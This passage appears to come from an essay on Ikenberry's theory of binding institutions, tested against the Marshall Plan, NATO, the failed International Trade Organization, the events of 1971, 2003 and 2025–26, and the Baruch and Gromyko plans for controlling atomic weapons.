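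Europeans changed the condition of joint planning more than any other. Many American officials hoped for a strong common authority and eventually a single European market, but Britain would not let such an authority make decisions about its economy. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which sixteen countries founded on 16 April 1948, therefore took decisions by unanimous agreement. Its members still had to compare their import plans and propose how to divide the aid, so each government had to defend its requests to the others.

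The most surprising American concession was to let European countries, under the Marshall Plan, remove restrictions on each other's goods while keeping restrictions on American ones. In 1950 the United States also helped to fund the European Payments Union, which settled debts among these countries. It had demanded convertibility within a year as a condition of its 1945 loan to Britain, but no major currency became convertible again until the end of 1958. The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen, whom Naef cites, credit the Marshall Plan's conditions with pushing Europe towards freer markets. If they are right, the United States got much of what it had wanted from the British loan, but more than ten years later and at several times the price.

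### The North Atlantic Treaty

Europeans asked for the military alliance. In December 1947, after talks with the Soviet Union over Germany had broken down, Bevin proposed to Marshall some form of western security system with American backing. Marshall wanted the Europeans to organise themselves first. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, which promised any member that was attacked "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". The five countries wanted a similar promise from the United States.

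The Senate would not promise to go to war automatically, because the constitution leaves that decision to Congress. State Department officials therefore involved senators early. In June 1948 the Senate voted 64 to 4 for a resolution, sponsored by the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, that supported American association with regional defence pacts. Formal talks began in July, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin.

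The main dispute was over Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty. A draft from December 1948 would have required each member to take at once "such military or other action" as might be necessary. Leading senators wanted the word "military" removed, but the Europeans feared that the guarantee would mean little without it. The final text treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, and requires each to help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This kept the mention of force that the Europeans wanted while letting each member decide whether to use it. Another article requires members to carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes, so Congress kept a role in the American decision.

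Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949, and it came into force on 24 August. It was the first peacetime military alliance the United States had joined with European states since the eighteenth century. Members could not give notice to leave for the first twenty years, which made the treaty much harder to abandon than the International Monetary Fund. The allies also influenced its scope. France obtained cover for its departments in Algeria and pressed successfully for Italy to join.

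Washington gained influence over western defence and, a few years later, over West Germany's army. When the Americans wanted German troops in the early 1950s, Germany's neighbours were alarmed. The solution was to place them inside a larger allied structure. In Ikenberry's account, this also required a binding American commitment to Europe, because the neighbours would accept a German army only if the Americans stayed.

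### What Congress would not accept

White's planners and their State Department colleagues intended to create a third institution alongside the Fund and the Bank, an International Trade Organization (ITO). The United States published its proposals in December 1945, at the same time as the British loan. After more than two years of talks in London, Geneva and Havana, 53 countries signed a charter in March 1948.

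By then the weaker countries had changed the charter a great deal. They had won exceptions for governments that were protecting employment, developing new industries or short of foreign currency, and each member was to have one vote whatever its size. American protectionists disliked the charter's limits on tariffs and quotas, and many supporters of free trade disliked the exceptions. Truman sent it to Congress in 1949, but neither chamber voted on it, and his administration gave up in December 1950. In 1947 the IMF had written that the importance of a successful trade organisation "can hardly be overemphasized", since countries could use import quotas to replace the currency restrictions that the IMF was trying to remove.

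The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade survived. Twenty-three countries had signed it in October 1947 as a stopgap until the International Trade Organization existed, and Truman could join using the tariff-cutting powers Congress had already given him. Members applied it provisionally and could keep existing laws that conflicted with parts of it.

Congress may have accepted the Fund because the United States had a veto there and rejected the ITO because it had none, but the timing also differed. Congress approved the Fund in 1945, when enthusiasm for new institutions was high, and considered the ITO when the Cold War was taking up most of its attention. Whatever the reason, the other governments had spent years improving a charter that the United States could not ratify.

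### Why did the allies accept?

In 1945 Britain accepted American conditions mainly out of need. It could not pay for its imports, and only the United States had enough dollars to lend. Hopes of working with the Soviet Union were fading but had not gone, so fear of it explains the later bargains better than it explains the International Monetary Fund and the loan to Britain. By 1949, after a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin, western European governments were asking for protection as well as money.

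European governments worried about American power, but they worried more that the United States would leave. Sir Oliver Franks, a British diplomat, later recalled that Bevin saw the prospect of aid in Marshall's speech, but his first thought was that the Americans would stay this time, instead of going home as they had after the First World War. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation", because European governments repeatedly asked the United States to take a larger part in their affairs.

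Lundestad's phrase "empire by invitation" fits Britain and Norway better than West Germany and Japan, which had much less choice because American troops arrived there as occupiers. In the 1950s, when some speculated that a Social Democratic government in West Germany might ask the troops to leave, an American official joked that the United States would respond by doubling their number.

Other countries' access to American decision-making also made the order easier to accept. Ikenberry stresses this access again in *Crisis of the Old Order*, the first chapter of a later book. In the loan talks, for example, British negotiators had sympathizers in the State Department who argued for a larger loan than the Treasury wanted. But the open system also strengthened the American negotiators' position, since they could plausibly say that Congress would not allow them to concede more.

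### Where binding fell short before

Britain's lead in 1815 was smaller than that of the United States in 1945, and it committed itself to less. It joined Austria, Prussia and Russia in an alliance against renewed French aggression, and the four agreed to meet regularly. Britain objected when the other powers wanted to use the alliance against revolutions, and by the early 1820s it was gradually withdrawing. The alliance had no permanent staff or voting rules, so little kept Britain in it once its interests differed from those of the others.

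The comparison with 1919 is closer. The Covenant of the League of Nations committed members to preserve one another's territory and independence against attack. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed a reservation under which the United States would have no obligation to defend another member unless Congress approved it in each case. President Wilson refused Lodge's terms, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919 and again in March 1920. A separate American promise to defend France never came to a vote, and the matching British promise lapsed with it.

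Article 5 is close to what Lodge wanted. Truman's officials avoided the stubbornness that Ikenberry blames for the failure of 1919 by consulting senators before they had a final text, but they also asked the Senate for a looser promise than Wilson had. Binding may therefore have succeeded in 1949 partly because the treaty bound the United States less tightly. The United States also faced a Soviet threat and had a much wider lead in power than in 1919, so the wording cannot explain the whole difference.

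### How free did Washington stay?

The texts of these agreements mostly support Ikenberry's admission that Washington tried to stay "as unencumbered as possible" while it bound others. The United States had a veto at the Fund and could leave at any time. Congress could stop Marshall aid at its next annual vote. The alliance was harder to leave, but each member could choose its own response to an attack. Britain, meanwhile, had a fixed deadline to make sterling convertible, and countries that took Marshall aid needed American permission to spend money in their own accounts.

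In practice the United States became more entangled than the treaty required. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the alliance would mean sending substantial numbers of American troops to Europe, and Acheson answered with a clear no. After war broke out in Korea, Truman sent four more divisions to Europe in 1951, though the treaty did not oblige him to. Once they were in place, an American president could hardly stay out of a war in Europe.

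In the early years, therefore, American money and soldiers mainly reassured the allies. They were expensive enough to show that the United States meant to stay, and they helped at once, while the institutions were still new. They did less to ease the allies' fear of domination, because the United States could threaten to withdraw them.

The bargains also took time.

| Bargain | Opening move | Outcome | Time taken |
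|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | Rival plans, 1941–42 | Fund's articles in force, December 1945 | Three to four years |
| British loan | Talks open, September 1945 | In effect, July 1946 | Ten months |
| Marshall Plan | Speech, June 1947 | Law signed, April 1948 | Ten months |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Bevin's proposal, December 1947 | In force, August 1949 | Twenty months |
| ITO | American proposals, December 1945 | Abandoned, December 1950 | Five years |

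The quick agreements mainly moved money from one government to others. Those that set general rules for many countries took longer, except for the North Atlantic Treaty, which was agreed faster because its members shared a common fear. A leader with only three years could have finished the treaty but might well have run out of time for Bretton Woods. The treaty came into force just five days before the United States lost its atomic monopoly, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

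## Did binding institutions make the American order last?

The United States soon lost its atomic monopoly, but most of the institutions it founded with its allies are still running. Ikenberry attributes their survival to the way they bound their members. It is hard to tell whether he is right about the first forty years, because the allies also feared the Soviet Union. That fear alone might have kept the allies together and given Washington a reason to treat them well.

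Ikenberry therefore puts special weight on the years after the Soviet threat disappeared. The order should have broken up in the 1990s if fear of the Soviet Union had held it together, and survived if the institutions had.

### The test of the 1990s

Many scholars expected the American order to break down. Most were realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states. Some predicted that NATO would weaken, others that regional blocs would form or that Germany and Japan would start balancing against the United States, meaning they would build up arms or alliances to offset its power.

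The realists' forecasts did not come true in the 1990s. Governments set up the World Trade Organization in 1995, 45 years after Truman gave up on the International Trade Organization, and NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. No ally organised against the United States, even as it came to account for about half of the world's military spending. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that the realists had overlooked binding and restraint, and that their forecasts were unlikely to come true later either.

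His prediction did better than theirs, though some realists answered that the United States was too far ahead for balancing to work. The 1990s also did not test whether the order would survive its founder's decline, which is the case that matters most to a temporary leader. The allies lost their common enemy in that decade, but the American lead grew.

### Bound, or simply trusted?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions can limit a hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate the others. He argued that an institution the hegemon controls can bind only the weaker members, while an independent one has no way to make the hegemon obey. Schweller thought the allies had not balanced against the United States in the 1990s because they saw little to fear from a country that shared their goals and had, in his view,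 little history of imperialism. He thought their institutions lasted because the allies were already at peace.

In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), Robert Jervis conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought that they matter earlier, by shaping what leaders want and which options they have. West Germany, for example, never built nuclear weapons, largely because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Lower tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade expanded trade, which increased domestic support for trade and helped make the stronger World Trade Organization possible.

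Henry Nau objected that Schweller had unknowingly abandoned realism. Realists say that great powers expand when they can, so a realist can't easily attribute the calm of the 1990s to America's good intentions. Schweller replied that the United States had in fact expanded. It had rushed to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. He did not think this looked like the behavior of a hegemon bound by institutions.

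Glaser argued in 2019 that binding can fail when a weak state most needs it. The damage to its reputation is often enough to deter a powerful state from breaking an agreement. But if the stakes are very high, the immediate gain can outweigh that damage, especially since governments tend to care less about future losses. Weak allies worry most about these cases, such as a major war in which their protector might abandon them.

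Glaser finds support in the founding of NATO. Britain and France feared that West Germany would become dangerous once it recovered. Some American officials, including George Kennan, favoured a purely European institution to contain it, but the British and French did not trust such an institution to succeed and wanted American power in Europe. Glaser thinks western Europeans sided with the United States because it was far away and seemed friendly, while the Soviet Union was close and seemed hostile, and that no special theory is needed to explain the alliance.

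Even so, Glaser gives institutions a role inside NATO. As West Germany grew stronger in the 1950s and 1960s, joint planning and the monitoring of members' forces allowed the allies to give it more influence while guarding against its power. This is very close to Ikenberry's idea of binding. But it bound West Germany, a weaker member, so it does not resolve Schweller's doubt about the hegemon.

### How far did the restraint extend?

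Porter (2018), in a paper for the Cato Institute, rejects the idea that the United States restrained itself and argues that it bent or broke liberal rules to build a supposedly liberal order. According to Porter, admiring histories focus on western Europe, where American leadership had the most consent, and leave out the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the shah of Iran, the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and the harsh economic programmes that developing countries had to adopt. Porter also suspects that these histories credit the order with a peace that nuclear weapons or memories of the Second World War may have produced.

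Some allies of the United States now say similar things. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the story of a rules-based order had always been partly false, because the strongest powers exempted themselves when it suited them. But he also said American power had helped keep sea lanes open and the financial system stable.

Ikenberry accepts much of this. In a preface in *Po zwycięstwie*, the Polish edition of *After Victory*, he concedes that American domination took older and rougher forms in Latin America and the Middle East (Ikenberry, 2019). He maintains that relations with western Europe and Japan were different because those countries could bargain with Washington and influence it. This answers Porter only by narrowing the theory to rich democratic allies. The same history would give a rival little reason to expect similar treatment.

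### Gold, 1971

By the late 1960s foreign central banks held far more dollars than the United States could redeem in gold at the fixed price of $35 an ounce. West Germany helped by promising in 1967 not to exchange its dollars for gold. On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped the exchange for everyone and put a 10% surcharge on many imports. He did not consult the International Monetary Fund first, despite the American promise at Bretton Woods.

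Nixon used the surcharge to press other governments to raise the value of their currencies, which would make American goods cheaper abroad. His Treasury secretary, John Connally, reportedly told European officials that the dollar was America's currency but their problem. The other governments agreed in December, and Washington then removed the surcharge. The dollar fell from 360 yen to 308, so the dollars in Japan's reserves lost about 14% of their value in yen.

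The United States lost little by ending the dollar's convertibility into gold. Much of the immediate loss fell on allies that had kept their dollars, some of them at American request. The new exchange rates collapsed in 1973, and in 1978 the Fund's members amended its articles to let each country choose its own exchange arrangements. The Fund survived and went on lending without its central rule. A leader that founds an organisation to lock in terms may therefore find that the organisation outlasts the terms.

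### Iraq, 2003

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, European allies offered to act under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, and the Bush administration turned the offer down. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq without an explicit United Nations mandate. According to *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, some supporters hoped the war would show challengers such as North Korea and Iran that the United States could and would defend its global position.

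Ikenberry notes in the preface to *Po zwycięstwie* that some of Bush's officials thought American dominance might sustain itself. His theory predicts that people who believe this will undervalue restraint.

The United States lost some cooperation. Turkey, a NATO member, refused to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory, so the Pentagon had to drop its plan for a large northern front. By 2005, Ikenberry was writing that the United States and its old allies seemed increasingly estranged. Iraqis suffered most from the war, which also killed and wounded many American soldiers and cost taxpayers heavily. But most of the American losses came from the fighting itself, and the United States would have suffered them even with a mandate.

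The institutions soon started working with Washington again. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Iraq, and in August NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan. This resilience weakens binding, because a leader that can ignore an institution and return to it within months has little reason to fear leaving.

Ikenberry took the war seriously as evidence against his theory and began to distinguish a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, the postwar institutions made drastic unilateral action by the United States impossible or very difficult. In the weak version, the United States can break away but loses legitimacy and cooperation when it does. He now finds the weak version more plausible, and suggests that Bush became more cooperative in his second term because of those losses. The war was also going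 badly by then, so it is hard to tell how much the losses contributed to the change.

### Tariffs and withdrawals, 2025 and 2026

In his second term, President Trump challenged the order more directly. Nye (2025) lists tariff threats that cast doubt on old alliances, along with withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, adds withdrawals from United Nations bodies and the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in 2025. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, treats the tariffs and the strain on NATO as parts of one retreat from hegemony.

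Formal exit was easy in most cases. The Paris agreement and the World Health Organization each required only a year's notice. The tariffs did cost Americans money, because American importers pay them and must then absorb the expense, charge customers more or persuade foreign suppliers to lower their prices. Foreign exporters also lost sales. People who had depended on American aid lost it and had no say in the decision.

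NATO was harder to leave. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Maben (2026) asked Ikenberry in February whether the alliance could survive without the United States. Ikenberry thought it could, and pointed out that formal American withdrawal would require an act of Congress. A president could still severely weaken the alliance without formally leaving it. Ikenberry expected other organisations to survive with less money, fewer members or more Chinese influence, and hoped that countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia would keep them working until a later American government returned.

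He was more pessimistic than before about the order as a whole and said its collapse had become more likely. The *Journal of Democracy* essay expects regional orders to overlap around weakened universal institutions, and warns that this will become harder to reverse. CISAC's *Don’t Give Up on Global Order* disputes what it calls a growing American consensus that the old order is already dead.

In their 2002 exchange, Schweller proposed a test. If institutions gradually change what governments want, as Jervis believed, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon declines. If the hegemon's power upholds the rules, states should break them more often as it declines. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit neither prediction neatly. Rule-breaking increased, but the hegemon itself did much of it. China, the main rising power, still wanted to preserve the multilateral trading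 system. Ikenberry attributes this to self-interest, since China's growth depends on exports.

Schweller's own explanation also looks weaker. If allies stayed calm because American intentions seemed benign, they had little protection once those intentions changed. By 2026 another realist, Walt (2026), was calling American power predatory in *The Predatory Hegemon*. Ikenberry told Maben that the mistrust would outlast Trump, because other governments now know that a president like him can come back.

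### Did Western institutions reassure Moscow?

Almost all of this evidence concerns allies. The Soviet Union is the best candidate for a rival that Western institutions reassured. In 1990 it agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO, even though it still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and Germany had invaded twice before.

Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders gave way with so little resistance partly because they could see that Western institutions made Western states less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. NATO would also limit the danger from a larger Germany. On this reading, the institutions led them to accept German unification sooner, and on terms more favourable to the West, than they otherwise would have.

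This reading is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. The Soviet economy was failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, could hardly have stopped unification without force. West Germany also promised 12 billion marks towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops, plus an interest-free loan. Jervis notes that France's François Mitterrand and Britain's Margaret Thatcher opposed unification despite decades of working with West Germany in the same institutions. If those institutions had not reassured Mitterrand and Thatcher, they may not have done much to reassure Gorbachev. The prospect of American troops staying in Germany could have reassured him more, which would support Glaser's emphasis on American power.

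What Western leaders told Moscow about NATO's future remains in dispute. On 9 February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or one inside it with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch east. Gorbachev said any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, gave similar assurances that winter.

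Washington dropped Baker's wording within weeks, because leaving half of a united country outside the alliance's protection made little sense. The final treaty, signed in Moscow on 12 September 1990, barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. It did not mention Poland, Hungary or Czechoslovakia, which still belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

Those who think the West broke its word say that spoken assurances count in diplomacy, and that Moscow made real concessions after hearing them. Their opponents reply that the talks concerned East Germany, and that Gorbachev later signed a treaty that contained no wider promise. In 2014 Gorbachev himself said that nobody had discussed NATO's expansion in 1990, but that its later expansion violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

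Judging by the current record, the West made no legally binding promise about NATO membership for countries east of Germany, but Soviet leaders had some reason to expect more restraint than they got. Russia had no vote in NATO with which to defend that expectation. A 1997 agreement gave it a forum for consultation but no veto, and the first three former Warsaw Pact countries joined NATO two years later. Glaser suspects that Americans who saw the alliance mainly as a pillar of a good order paid too little attention to how it looked from Moscow. Russia saw a threat in the same commitments that new members sought for protection.

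### What lasted, and whom did it bind?

The case that binding institutions made the American order last is fairly strong, and some of the best evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund. The American share of its votes has roughly halved since 1947, to about 16.5%. As the share fell, members raised the majority required for the most important decisions to 85%, so the United States can still veto them. Its power at the Fund has outlasted much of the economic dominance that secured it. But the United States is still the strongest state, so nobody has yet seen how the order would work under a leader that had fallen behind.

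The evidence that institutions bound the United States is much weaker. In 1971, 2003 and 2025 a president set aside an international rule he found inconvenient, and no institution stopped him. The damage that the weak version of Ikenberry's argument predicts did occur, but much of it came late or fell on other countries.

In the preface to *Po zwycięstwie*, Ikenberry now describes binding as a looser process, in which members keep meeting and arguing, groups at home develop an interest in the arrangement, and officials come to regard it as normal. He says there is no evidence that institutions lock states into formal rules as a democratic constitution might. He also admits that his original theory neglected domestic politics and assumed that the leading state would want to stay engaged with the world.

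In 2026 the clearest legal obstacle to the United States leaving NATO was a domestic requirement that Congress consent. Ikenberry told Maben that restoring American credibility would require Congress to limit what presidents can do by executive order and to reclaim its role in tariffs and security.

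## What did the Baruch Plan ask of each side, and in what order?

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American government offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only after other countries had opened their mines and plants to an international body. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The order mattered because whoever moved first had to trust the other side to follow.

### Planning for a short monopoly

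American officials expected from the start to lose their lead. In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came just under five years later. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bush and Conant wanted to share scientific information with all countries, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. They feared that more secrecy would start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and they did not think the United States could monopolise the raw materials.

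In November 1945 Bush arranged these ideas in a sequence. First, the United Nations would set up an agency to spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research. Then inspectors would start work while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, and eventually the most secret manufacturing know-how. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

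Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version, which a committee under two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, drew up in December. The committee kept the stages but allowed the process to move on before a stage was complete. That would have made it harder for either government to block progress by complaining that a stage was unfinished, but it would also have weakened the protection that the stages gave the United States.

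Byrnes took the plan to Moscow that month, and the Soviet government proved surprisingly willing to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. Its one demand, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In exchange, the Soviets accepted that the commission would work by stages, each meant to build the confidence needed for the next. The wording on stages was stricter than Cohen and Pasvolsky's. So before anyone had written a detailed plan, each government had secured the principle it would later refuse to give up.

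### An authority that owns the dangerous parts

Byrnes next asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the controls the United States would need, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, led them. The others were three company executives and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) submitted *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

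The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work. A uranium mine or a large reactor serves a power programme and a bomb programme equally well, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The consultants proposed barring governments from running such facilities. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would also own the refineries, the plants that separate uranium and the reactors that make plutonium. The consultants wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so anybody else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason.

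The Authority would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb. The consultants thought that interesting work would attract better scientists than policing would. The Authority's engineers would visit national laboratories and power stations to give advice, and would notice anything odd while there.

In case the plan failed, the consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its own soil. A seizure would clearly warn other governments, which could respond by taking over the facilities near them. But in 1946 the big plants were all in the United States, and creating a balance would have taken years of building in other countries.

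Governments and companies would keep the activities the consultants considered safe. They could run research reactors, produce radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and, some years later, operate power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which it would contaminate to make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. The consultants believed that reversing the process would be difficult and easy to detect.

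Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible, and 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice. This damaged the whole design, because the line between safe and dangerous activities depended on denaturing. If leased fuel could be used in a bomb, the Authority would have to own the power stations too, or rely on the kind of inspection the consultants distrusted.

As a further safeguard, the consultants suggested leaving no place in a power reactor where the operator could insert uranium or thorium. They could not explain why thorium was a problem, because it was still secret that a reactor can turn thorium into bomb material. Foreign governments would have had to take the need to exclude it on trust. The consultants assumed that uranium was rare enough for one organisation to control, but prospectors later found it in unexpected places.

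### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Senators trusted Baruch, who had promised them in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's consent. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which he presented on 14 June 1946, kept most of their design but changed several parts.

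The most important change concerned punishment. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out, so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property
- wilfully interfering with its work
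- running a dangerous project without its licence

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so a permanent member could block its own punishment. Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He said this exception to the veto applied only to atomic energy.

Baruch's argument for speed exposed a weakness in the consultants' idea of balance. A country that started from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants around the world would prevent any one country from having a large advantage, but it would also bring every host country closer to a bomb.

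The veto clause probably would not have made punishment more certain. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which governments could make without a Security Council vote. The clause would still have let a majority declare a war against a violator lawful. The United States would also have lost its veto in such cases, but it needed one less because most UN members usually sided with it. The Soviet Union would have lost a protection it had insisted on in Moscow six months earlier.

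Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. The consultants had wanted the Authority to run all uranium mines, and mining executives lobbied Baruch against this. He proposed to put uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", a vaguer term, with the form of control depending on the geology and economics of each deposit. He wanted as little interference as possible with private and corporate arrangements. The Authority would still run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. But if companies went on mining uranium, the Authority would have to check lawful businesses for unlawful activity, which the consultants had tried to avoid. Baruch was also more cautious than the consultants about denaturing, and said that the public had overestimated it.

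The early survey of raw materials was not really Baruch's idea, although Zaidi and Dafoe treat it as central to his plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already described control of raw materials as the first job the Authority must undertake. An early survey made practical sense, since no organisation can control uranium without knowing where it is, and it also happened to suit the United States.

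### What if the talks had collapsed halfway?

Neither Baruch nor the consultants set a timetable. The consultants at first wrote little about stages, and added a discussion of them because Acheson's committee insisted. Bush, who sat on the committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. If the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would have the stronger military.

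Baruch left the details of the stages to the treaty, but he said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over everything it knew about production only when the whole control system was working effectively, with punishments in place. The letter in which Acheson's committee passed on the consultants' work is the best guide to the order of the earlier steps. The committee expected the Authority to take over raw materials, then industrial production and finally explosives, and it suggested releasing secrets at four points during the process. The table below combines that order with Baruch's conditions. The last column is an inference about where a collapse would have left the two countries.

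| Point reached | What the United States has given | What the Soviet Union has given | Position after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks | Enough science for others to judge the plan | Nothing yet | American monopoly intact, Soviet programme perhaps up to a year faster |
| Authority founded, raw materials surveyed | Most remaining science, ore data, control of its ore | Ore data, access for foreign geologists, control of its ore | United States keeps its bombs, plants and know-how, Soviet deposits no longer secret |
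| Authority takes over production | Industrial know-how, legal control of its plants | Any plants of its own | United States keeps its bombs and can seize the largest plants, other countries may have new plants to seize |
| Authority takes over explosives | Bombs, bomb designs, weapons research | Any weapons research of its own | Rough balance, with a bomb about a year away for any country that seizes a plant |

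Only the Americans would have revealed anything during the UN talks. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, and thought that a slower programme would gain very little. The consultants expected the American monopoly to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever happened. It ended less than three and a half years after they finished their work.

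The raw materials stage would have been the most lopsided. Every member would have to tell the Authority what it knew about ore, and the United States would also release most of its remaining scientific secrets, which a country trying to build its first bomb could use. But the Soviet Union would have to let foreign geologists travel through a closed country, while the Americans had already named their main atomic sites in public. If the talks then failed, the Soviet Union would still have no bomb, and American planners would know where its uranium was and might have learned much else about its territory.

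Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could abandon the process early and lose very little. The consultants had openly made much the same point as reassurance, writing that if the effort collapsed at any time during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This was a good argument to put to Congress, but the Soviet government could also read it.

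The American advantage would have begun to shrink substantially only when the Authority took over production. Even then, the largest plants would have been on American soil until the Authority had built others, which would have taken years. American engineers would also have kept their experience of making bombs, which no treaty could transfer. By the last stage, though, no country would have legally owned atomic weapons, bomb material or the plants that make it, and the United States would have made a real concession by giving up a weapon that it alone possessed.

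The United States would therefore have had to disarm only after the Soviet Union had given up much of its secrecy. By then the United States might have had less reason to keep its promise. Baruch's final text, from December 1946, let the UN Atomic Energy Commission decide when one stage was complete and another could begin. The United States would not have decided alone when it had to disarm, but ten of the commission's twelve members were about to vote with it.

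### Gromyko's reverse order

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that began with giving up atomic weapons, the step the American plan left until last. Under his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946), members would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop producing and storing them. Within three months of the convention taking effect, they would destroy all the weapons they had, finished or unfinished. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators severely.

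The convention did not provide for inspections. Gromyko separately proposed that the commission set up two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to ensure compliance, including through sanctions. Control would thus come after the ban. He opposed any weakening of the veto. The convention needed Security Council approval and ratification by the permanent members, so the United States could have blocked it, just as the Soviet Union could block Baruch's treaty.

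Suppose this process had collapsed after the three months. The United States would have destroyed its bombs, which numbered fewer than twenty even in 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The Soviet Union had none to destroy. But the convention covered weapons and did not mention the plants, the stocks of material or the people who knew how to use them. The Americans could probably have made new bombs well before the Soviet Union made its first, so their lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

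A convention that appeared to succeed would have been more dangerous for the United States. American factories would have stopped making bombs in full view of Congress and the press, while Soviet scientists could have carried on in secret. Without inspectors, the Americans would have had little chance of finding out. If they had, they would have had to rely on Soviet courts to punish the offenders, or on a Security Council where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

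In June 1947 the Soviet government filled part of this gap. It proposed an international commission whose inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically, weigh and analyse materials, examine records and carry out special inspections when they suspected a violation. Governments would continue to own the plants, and the inspectors could only recommend action to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. Most members of the UN commission considered this inadequate. They objected that it offered little against undeclared plants and would not allow inspectors to stay permanently in a country. The consultants had seen more or less the same weaknesses in relying on inspection.

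Each plan let the country proposing it keep its best protection until the other side had given something up. The United States would have kept its bombs until the Soviet Union opened its territory, and the Soviet Union would have opened it only after the United States destroyed them. A compromise was possible in principle. For example, the Americans could have stopped making new bombs when the survey of raw materials began, because Acheson's committee had not set a date for ending production. But Baruch had made a complete and working control system a condition for that step.

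### Ten to none

In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Work continued on the technical questions, and in the autumn a committee of scientists reported that it had found no reason to think effective control technically impossible. Most of the committee's information had come from the United States, and its Soviet member attached a reservation calling the conclusions hypothetical because the available information was limited and incomplete.

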